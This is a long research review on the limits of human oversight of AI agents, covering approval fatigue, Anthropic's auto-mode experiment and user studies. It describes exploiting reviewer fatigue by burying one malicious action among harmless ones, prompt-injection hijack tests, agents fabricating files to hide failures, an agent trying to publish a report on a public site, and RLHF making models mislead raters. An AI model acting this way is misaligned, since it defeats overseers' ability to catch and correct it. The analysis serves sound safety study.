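The person reading the flags sees a real one about every 67 minutes, after about 55 false ones. The closest research is on people who search pictures for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rays of suitcases. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Expertise offers only limited protection, since trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

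*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. It separated a searcher's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a target from everything else, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports one. Rarity made the criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. If the same is true of flagged commands, a tired reader can still recognise a bad one, but it has to look worse before she refuses it.

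The shift was larger when searchers learned after each picture whether they had been right. Developers constantly get similar feedback when a harmless command runs and nothing bad happens, though a command that secretly copies passwords to a stranger may look just as reassuring. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because reading a command is quite different from searching a picture. The smaller studies in the analysis also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results.

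Doctors who dismiss software warnings offer a closer comparison in some ways. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This doesn't fit the simple idea that attention falls as work accumulates, and it suggests that removing repetitive prompts might help more than shortening the reviewer's day. The study did not check which reminders deserved to be accepted, however, so some of the dismissals may have been good decisions.

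### Oversight as a limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to explore the idea behind its two imaginary guards, that more requests can make an agent less safe. A combination of fixed rules and a language model gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. At first she catches every dangerous action, but after *C* requests she begins to tire. Her chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* requests is

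*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

So her catch rate falls by two percentage points with every further request until she catches only one dangerous action in five. A low threshold sends her more actions, so fewer dangerous ones go unflagged, but she misses more of those she reviews. The total number missed is lowest at an intermediate threshold.

| Requests before she tires (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she gets everything |
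|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model that assumes how fast reviewers tire, which nobody measured. *Oversight Has a Capacity* states that the result follows from the assumed decline. The formula doesn't account for rest. If the reviewer tired slowly enough, sending her every action would be the safest policy in the same simulation. The miss rates are also high partly because the 125 actions were deliberately difficult.

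Under the formula, the reader in the worked example, with *C* at 25, would begin to tire after half an hour and reach her worst after about an hour and a quarter. The half hour happens to match the vigilance research Bainbridge cites, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for much longer than that. But someone answering almost one request a minute is in a different situation, and nobody knows whether her attention would follow a similar curve.

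An attacker could also exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with *C* at 25, when the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent her 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack worked equally well against both guards.

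### One reviewer, many agents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and in greater volume than their supervisors can follow. Each added agent makes it worse, and an organisation may not notice it because it can begin long before anything goes wrong.

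Several agents working together are also harder to understand than one, because no single log contains all the reasoning behind what they did. In mid-2025, for example, four agents were organising an event when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A person approving each action would have had little reason to stop an agent from creating an empty file.

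A supervisor of many agents cannot read everything they do, so she has to decide which of them need her attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the interface must summarise the agents' goals, recent actions and pending decisions. This reduces how much she has to read, but she is then judging a summary and will miss whatever it omits.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The worked example calculated how many people it would take to keep up with agents working at a given speed. An organisation can instead limit the agents to what its staff can read properly, though it will give up much of the benefit it bought them for.

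### Capability

The capability gap, the amount by which a system exceeds its reviewer at the task, creates a problem that more time and staff may not solve. As Bainbridge described long before language models, designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and does so faster, she can't verify in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if her judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it isn't clear why it should be good enough to assess them. Green makes much the same argument about government agencies.

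This proves less than it seems to, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Someone who could never write a program to sort a million names can still check whether a sample of the result is in order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues which found that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. Software is often easier to verify, as Reid and colleagues explain, because programs can test its outputs and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Experiments are needed to show how well people can judge work they could not have done themselves, and the answer probably varies by task.

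It also matters what the reviewer is judging. The user whose agent tried to get full administrative control of a cloud account may have known far less about cloud permissions than the agent did, but she knew what she had asked for. In Allegheny County and in the bail courts, the better reviewers used information that the software lacked, and a user's knowledge of what she wants is the same kind of information. She keeps this advantage even if the agent gets better at cloud administration, but she loses it if she can no longer tell what a command would do.

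More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous in the worked example, the reader would see one real flag among more than 550, and research on visual search suggests she would become even more reluctant to refuse. Less harm could still result. With no reviewer, an agent that is ten times safer would complete as many dangerous actions as the original agent would with a reviewer who catches 90% of them. A falling catch rate is a reason to stop relying on the reviewer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more harm is getting through.

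### Skills that fade

Bainbridge was especially concerned with what automation does to operators over the years. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching the controls may be a beginner again when she takes over. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results. They usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

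She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. (De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same question about call workers hired after the risk score arrived.) She suggested that operators spend part of each shift in manual control or, if that was impractical, practise on simulators. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the most investment in training. She still expected people to keep a substantial role, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Her point about public acceptance is an early version of the reassurance claim, although she doesn't present it as a criticism.

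Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to agents. A programmer who used to write code now approves it, so she gets less practice at the work that taught her what bad code looks like. She starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its stated plan. As her judgement weakens, she relies on these shortcuts more, so overseeing the agent gradually makes her worse at it.

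Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they present it as a possibility rather than something researchers have observed. Companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will reward agents for producing such summaries, even if no one intends this. The next version's work will then be easier to approve and harder to check.

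Their evidence for lost skill is also indirect. It includes programmers' accounts of feeling bored and distant from their code, research on other uses of AI, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would follow people who supervise agents for a year and compare how many planted errors they catch at the start and the end. Without such a test, the argument that supervising agents erodes skill extrapolates from older kinds of automation, where the problem is well established.

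Mitchell and colleagues consider the view, among others, that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, while a person supervising an agent is asked to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The first reply is stronger, because rapid change could also make today's findings about fatigue outdated.

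They partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, few users read them closely, and even good ones depend on the judgement that is fading. Some recent experiments support their caution. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on records of an agent's steps. They concluded that showing the process is important but has serious shortcomings, partly because agents build in assumptions and users change their minds about what counts as correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects in some tasks than in others.

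The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once agents are better aligned and reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training agents on human approval cannot produce it if people have become careless about what they approve. Developers might still achieve it by other means. But a company that expects to succeed still has to supervise the agents it sells in the meantime, and partial progress will make the remaining dangers rarer and so easier to miss.

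The critics' proposals include planting known errors, having people regularly work without the agent, and rotating reviewers between tasks. The critics object to how companies currently arrange oversight, but leave open the possibility that people could do it well.

### What makes agents easier to oversee

A developer can often test an agent's command in an isolated copy of the project before letting it run on the real one. A court has no comparable way to test what a defendant would do if released. The program running the agent can also log every action for a reviewer to check later, and the reviewer can sometimes undo damage, for instance by restoring a deleted file from a backup. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect, because without it they can approve actions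 but not meaningfully intervene.

Oversight of agents is also much easier to test. A software company can plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command at any time and see who stops it, without waiting for a computer fault like Allegheny's. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a careful, unhurried evaluation finds. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of testing agents before businesses deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Green asks government agencies for something similar, but such tests cost far less with agents.

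Planted errors might even improve attention. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made searchers more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. But Bainbridge cautions that making an automatic system fail more often just to keep its operator alert would destroy the operator's trust in it. A company would therefore need to tell reviewers afterwards which dangerous requests were tests, so they don't conclude that the agent has become unreliable.

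Finally, "dangerous" is often easier to check than "fair". An engineer can determine whether a command would delete the customer database, but deciding whether to jail a young defendant because young people reoffend more often requires a view about what punishment is for. The difference is one of degree, since people who agree about what a command will do can still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and they agreed only moderately about which of its 125 actions were risky (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The actions included many borderline cases, and human reviewers might agree more or less than the model's three roles did.

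These advantages shrink when an action has effects outside the developer's own machine. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for consequential, irreversible actions. Nobody can make a published password secret again, and a developer can't use a copy of the project to find out how a customer will react to an email.

### What makes them harder

An agent's error that a reviewer misses is less likely to come to light through the person it harms than an error in sentencing or social work. Eric Loomis knew that a judge had seen his risk score, and he could take his sentence to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A family that gets an unwarranted visit from a social worker at least knows about the visit. Most of an agent's commands have no human recipient who could object. If an agent exposes a customer's records, the customer may learn of it months later or never,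 and she has no decision to appeal. Some errors may still come to light because they make the software fail visibly.

The reviewer may also want the agent to succeed. Someone who supervises her own coding agent is also waiting for its code, so every refusal delays her work. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, which makes it harder to have fitting intentions. Their example is a personnel manager who has to guard against unfair hiring while inviting only the strongest candidates. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to somebody who gains nothing from an approval. But that reviewer would know less about what the user wanted, and this knowledge is one of the few advantages people have over a more capable agent. Self-interest can also make a user careful when her own files are at risk, though it gives her much less reason to protect strangers whose data the agent can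 reach.

Unlike a risk score, a supervised agent can influence what its supervisor sees. A coding agent may write the description in the approval box, the summary of its work and the tests meant to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and other work in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. The log of commands is better evidence than the agent's own account if the surrounding program records it and the agent cannot change it. But the log is the longest and least readable account, so a busy supervisor has a strong reason to read the summary instead.

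The form of supervision affects how serious this is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that people see different information depending on where in the process they supervise, so someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in a single command.

### Oversight for its own sake

People in courts and welfare offices review software for reasons besides catching its errors. A defendant has an interest in having a person hear his side and answer for the decision, even if that person predicts no better than the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues focus on reducing risk, but they list other hopes people have for oversight, including better judgement in unusual cases that affect an individual. Virginia's judges did something like this when they spared young offenders whom the score rated as risky. A judge who catches few of an algorithm's errors may therefore still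 provide part of what due process requires.

Most of an agent's actions don't raise these concerns. Whether a person or a program approves `npm test`, for example, doesn't affect anyone's dignity. The detection claim therefore matters more for agents than it did for risk scores, because a human reviewer who doesn't catch dangerous commands has little else to contribute. Replacing her with an automated reviewer is also less troubling, if the automated one catches more. The concerns do apply when an agent decides benefit claims or rejects job applicants, because the people affected may reasonably want a person to be responsible for the decision.

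## People approving agents' actions: an experiment and usage records

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of whether people stop an agent's dangerous commands. It did so when announcing that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer checks the agent's commands instead of the user being asked to approve each action. If the reviewer blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

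### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

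| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the totals of 143 and 937, and the 800 and the 6. The rest follows by subtraction.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 937, or 89%. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person read every prompt would therefore have stopped six more dangerous commands than the automated reviewer alone, and 110 would still have been missed.

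The testers did worse on the commands that the automated reviewer got wrong, where a human check could have helped most. They refused 5% of the commands it wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of six. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands were probably harder for both to catch.

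The figure of 943 also applies only if either reviewer can block a command alone. If the machine only flags commands and the person decides, the result could be far worse. Testers who treated the 937 flagged commands like any other prompt would have approved 800 and stopped 137. People might examine a command more carefully if it came with a warning, but the testers in this experiment saw no warnings.

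### How much of it is fatigue

Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic also does not say that it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

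Even if these figures are taken at face value, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so keeping sessions short would raise the catch rate only to about 17%. The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* does better than that even when most fatigued. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through permission boxes, which shorter sessions would not change.

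### What people do with real prompts

Records of ordinary use don't show what share of bad actions people catch, but they do show how often people refuse and how many have stopped checking. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. The rise doesn't prove that users had become more careless, since the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands. The figure also covers only the prompts that people still see.

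Many people see few approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter for a language such as Python, and a script can do almost anything a shell command can. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to users with such a rule.) 62% of users had either tried the mode that skips every prompt or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

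For those users, the alternative to an automated reviewer is usually no review. Anthropic first intended auto mode for them, and conceded in its earlier article that the feature is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. The case for making it the default for everyone therefore also depends on the claim that the typical user is not careful, and the experiment bears on that claim.

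Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

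The comparison doesn't show that manual approval caused the extra harm. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, so anyone who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If a blocked command is enough to flag a session, auto mode would have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened. Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how common serious harm is in ordinary use.

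The grading is also a weakness, because the grading model had to interpret what users said to decide whether they had asked for an action, and the automated reviewer's most common errors are in this same step. A grader that made the same errors would miss some of the harm that auto mode let through.

### Whose code was it?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it wants people to leave its newer models running for hours. This interest does not make the count of 143 wrong, but a company with an interest in the result may choose a comparison that favours it. The important choice here was to have people review commands in a project that was not theirs.

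The testers had nothing to lose if the command ran. They also lacked a user's knowledge of what she wants from her own project and what she meant by her request, and the automated reviewer's mistakes suggest how much that knowledge could matter. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped an employee's instructions, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer counted this as consent to a "force-push", which overwrites the history of the code.

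People do sometimes catch such actions in their own work. Of the 52 actions Anthropic compiled, some had been refused by an employee and others had been flagged afterwards. A developer on her own project might therefore do much better than 13.6%. But she might still do worse than one would hope, because she wants the task finished and may have watched the agent behave well for months. The testers, by contrast, knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

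The machine reviewer has a high catch rate but blocks few harmless commands. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower check reasons about whatever the filter stopped and releases most of the false alarms, along with a few dangerous commands. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a command. In Anthropic's tests, adding those explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the reviewer's judgements worse. A person looking at an approval box sees the agent's description along with the command.

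Anthropic writes that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it reports manual results only for the experiment and the flagged sessions. In the other tests, attackers targeted the software. In one, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode's reviewer switched off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The test also did not measure whether a person would have noticed the attacks.

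### The 11% that got through

The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his weblog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. He also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A malicious software package includes instructions to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data, though each command looks like ordinary preparation. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

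The 11% is a poor argument for going back to human approval, because the testers missed 86% of the same commands and caught only six of the 116 in question. It is a better argument against relying on either kind of approval, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to get past the reviewer only once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked auto mode on Anthropic's behalf, got 12% of its synthetic attacks past the reviewer at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it. Willison instead looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage a wrongly approved command can do.

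Anthropic's August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its earlier article says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of such changes. But the experiment tested people who were busy with something else and hadn't been told that a particular prompt mattered, so it did not measure careful review. Anthropic's advice is consistent with its results only if people review much better when they know that the stakes are high.

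### Do high stakes make people careful?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never let an agent act with full administrative rights. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the entire C drive. He questions such requests and, if a deletion is justified, prefers to do it himself.

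In the same survey, 47.7% of respondents said they generally read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to go faster. If these answers are accurate and Anthropic's testers were at all similar, many of the testers who approved a dangerous command must have believed they were reading their prompts carefully.

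*From Delegation to Action Approval* casts more doubt on the idea that high stakes are enough. In its survey, 203 developers reported how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, from running destructive commands to reading secret files. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% still did so, which is not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else.

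Developers who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking, at 70% against 43%. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more without close review, and they did not compensate by using more safeguards.

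These are self-reports from volunteers, and associations like these can't show what makes someone careless. A developer may have a good reason to approve requests quickly, such as running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little harm. However, developers who inspect the agent's code changes line by line less often approved destructive commands, access to secrets or sensitive data, or changes to production settings without looking. Perhaps careful people check both code and requests, or perhaps having something concrete to inspect makes odd requests easier to notice.

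### A day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an independent experiment with a very different result. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands that included 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

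The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and still let through 94% of the necessary actions. Several differences between the studies could explain the higher catch rate. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that might include dozens of harmless ones. Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money. Yan's participants also had no task besides supervising, and they had answered questions about spending, deletion and private data before starting, which may have made them more alert.

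The two studies also asked people to detect different things. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Eighty-eight percent of the people approving every action allowed that call, and many of them may have welcomed it. This group blocked 68% of the other overreach.

For another 44 people, a model screened the actions first. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached, so only three of the prompts were false alarms. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than those who answered all 18 prompts. The prompts looked the same in both groups and carried no warning. Accurate screening therefore achieves little if the prompts don't show what is wrong with the actions.

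The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. This group did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach, although deciding calmly before any prompts arrive ought to help. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

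It isn't clear why they approved so much. It was partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Participants may have felt that whatever still reached them was probably all right because they had written the rules. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes its results somewhat less reliable than those of the other two groups.

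Participants reported a high degree of control under all three arrangements, with no reliable difference between them. Those who blocked the least felt about as much in control as the others. The experiment supports a small part of the reassurance claim, namely that being asked for permission can reassure people whether or not it protects them.

### Reviewing the finished work

Approval fatigue should matter less when someone reviews a finished product, because they don't have to answer a stream of prompts. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. In two others, the code had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers had told all participants that passing the checks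 did not guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers succeeded more often than beginners (57% against 17%), but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants who delegate work to agents every day were not detectably better at checking it than those with less experience.

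A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be smaller. Results also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but it fits the idea that reviewers need to find out what they missed.

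Better displays don't reliably help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of an agent's work on the web so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, the new design made them quicker at finding errors but not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A company that looked only at speed and user satisfaction would have judged the design a success.

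### One action at a time, or the whole plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual commands, which suggests that they are willing to challenge it. The failure may lie more in reviewing one action at a time than in human review itself. A plan appears once, in readable prose, and the user is well placed to judge whether it matches what they wanted.

That also matches what developers say they watch for. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) likewise found that developers do much of their supervising before the agent acts, by setting limits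 and planning the work with it. Approval prompts during the task capture little of this.

But 39% is an override rate, and a user may reject a plan because she has thought of something better or wants a different button colour. She loses little by rejecting it, because no work has been done yet. Anthropic planted no dangerous steps in the plans, so the figure isn't evidence that people would catch them.

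The catch rates that do exist come from other forms of review.

| What people reviewed | How common the problem was | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commands during a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Everyday actions, all needing approval | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Everyday actions, after a model's screening | 7 of 10 prompts | 53.9% |
| Finished code with a hidden defect | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

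These tasks differ too much for anyone to attribute the gaps to the form of review alone. Still, people did considerably better in all three other settings than with a long run of coding prompts, so it would be wrong to treat 13.6% as a measure of human ability. A better form of review probably wouldn't solve the problem, though, because people still missed 40% to 60% of what they were supposed to catch when they had few prompts, plain language or a finished product to examine.

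The studies that involve plans are not encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's step-by-step plan for tasks such as organising a trip or exchanging currency before the agent carried it out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, taking part in the planning did not help people judge when to trust the agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so its mistakes may have differed from those of current agents.

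Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem. Their participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve consequential steps, but when asked to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, the agent gave a wrong final answer in ten of twelve cases. In a later test of three ways to summarise an agent's work, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the format that most emphasised the overall process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. A sensible plan can make people less inclined to check the agent's actions.

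Some dangerous actions also don't appear in any plan. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated reviewer blocked the attempt. Anyone shown the original plan would rightly have approved it, because Claude turned to the public site only after the upload failed. Approving plans therefore can't replace checking individual actions, though a person doesn't have to do the checking.

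Another option is to ask people only about the actions that matter most. Singapore's official guidance on agents recommends human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Microsoft has told American standards officials that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Developers seem to want something similar. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers would like the agent to check with them before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% would like it to check when their instructions are ambiguous.

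This would spare people most of the harmless prompts, and only the user can clear up an ambiguous instruction. But Yan's second group already had a short list of mostly justified prompts and still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. Selective approval probably needs prompts that look different from routine ones and explain why the agent has stopped, for example that the user asked for read-only access but the command would grant full control. No participants in these experiments saw such a prompt.

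## Experiments on judging work beyond the reviewer's ability

The people in these experiments could have recognised most of what they missed. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a lounge pass obviously costs money. Fewer prompts or clearer wording might have helped those reviewers, but neither will help someone who can't tell good work from bad however long she looks.

People overseeing the older algorithms rarely had to judge work beyond their ability. Allegheny County's call workers could screen a report without the score, and bail judges couldn't check a forecast only because the future hadn't happened yet. An agent, by contrast, may deliver cryptography that its user couldn't have written in a year and can't follow. The plant operators Bainbridge described had a milder version of this problem, since they couldn't check the computer's decisions as it made them.

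Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes to Bowman and colleagues (2022). It is hard to study because an experimenter must know the right answer to score the reviewer, which rules out tasks beyond everyone's ability. Researchers therefore create the ability gap artificially by giving reviewers very little time, hiding information from them, or having a weaker AI model stand in for the human. These methods give different results.

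### Wrong answers that look right

Many companies train language models on human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training rewards those too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch.

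The researchers had people judge a model's work from before and after such training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers got a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose an answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

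Wen and colleagues compared how often people accepted wrong answers from each version. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the catch rates.

| Task | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

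The models had barely become more accurate. With the first kind of training, the readers judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Neither the readers nor the students were making less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and a wrong program could pass every test they wrote.

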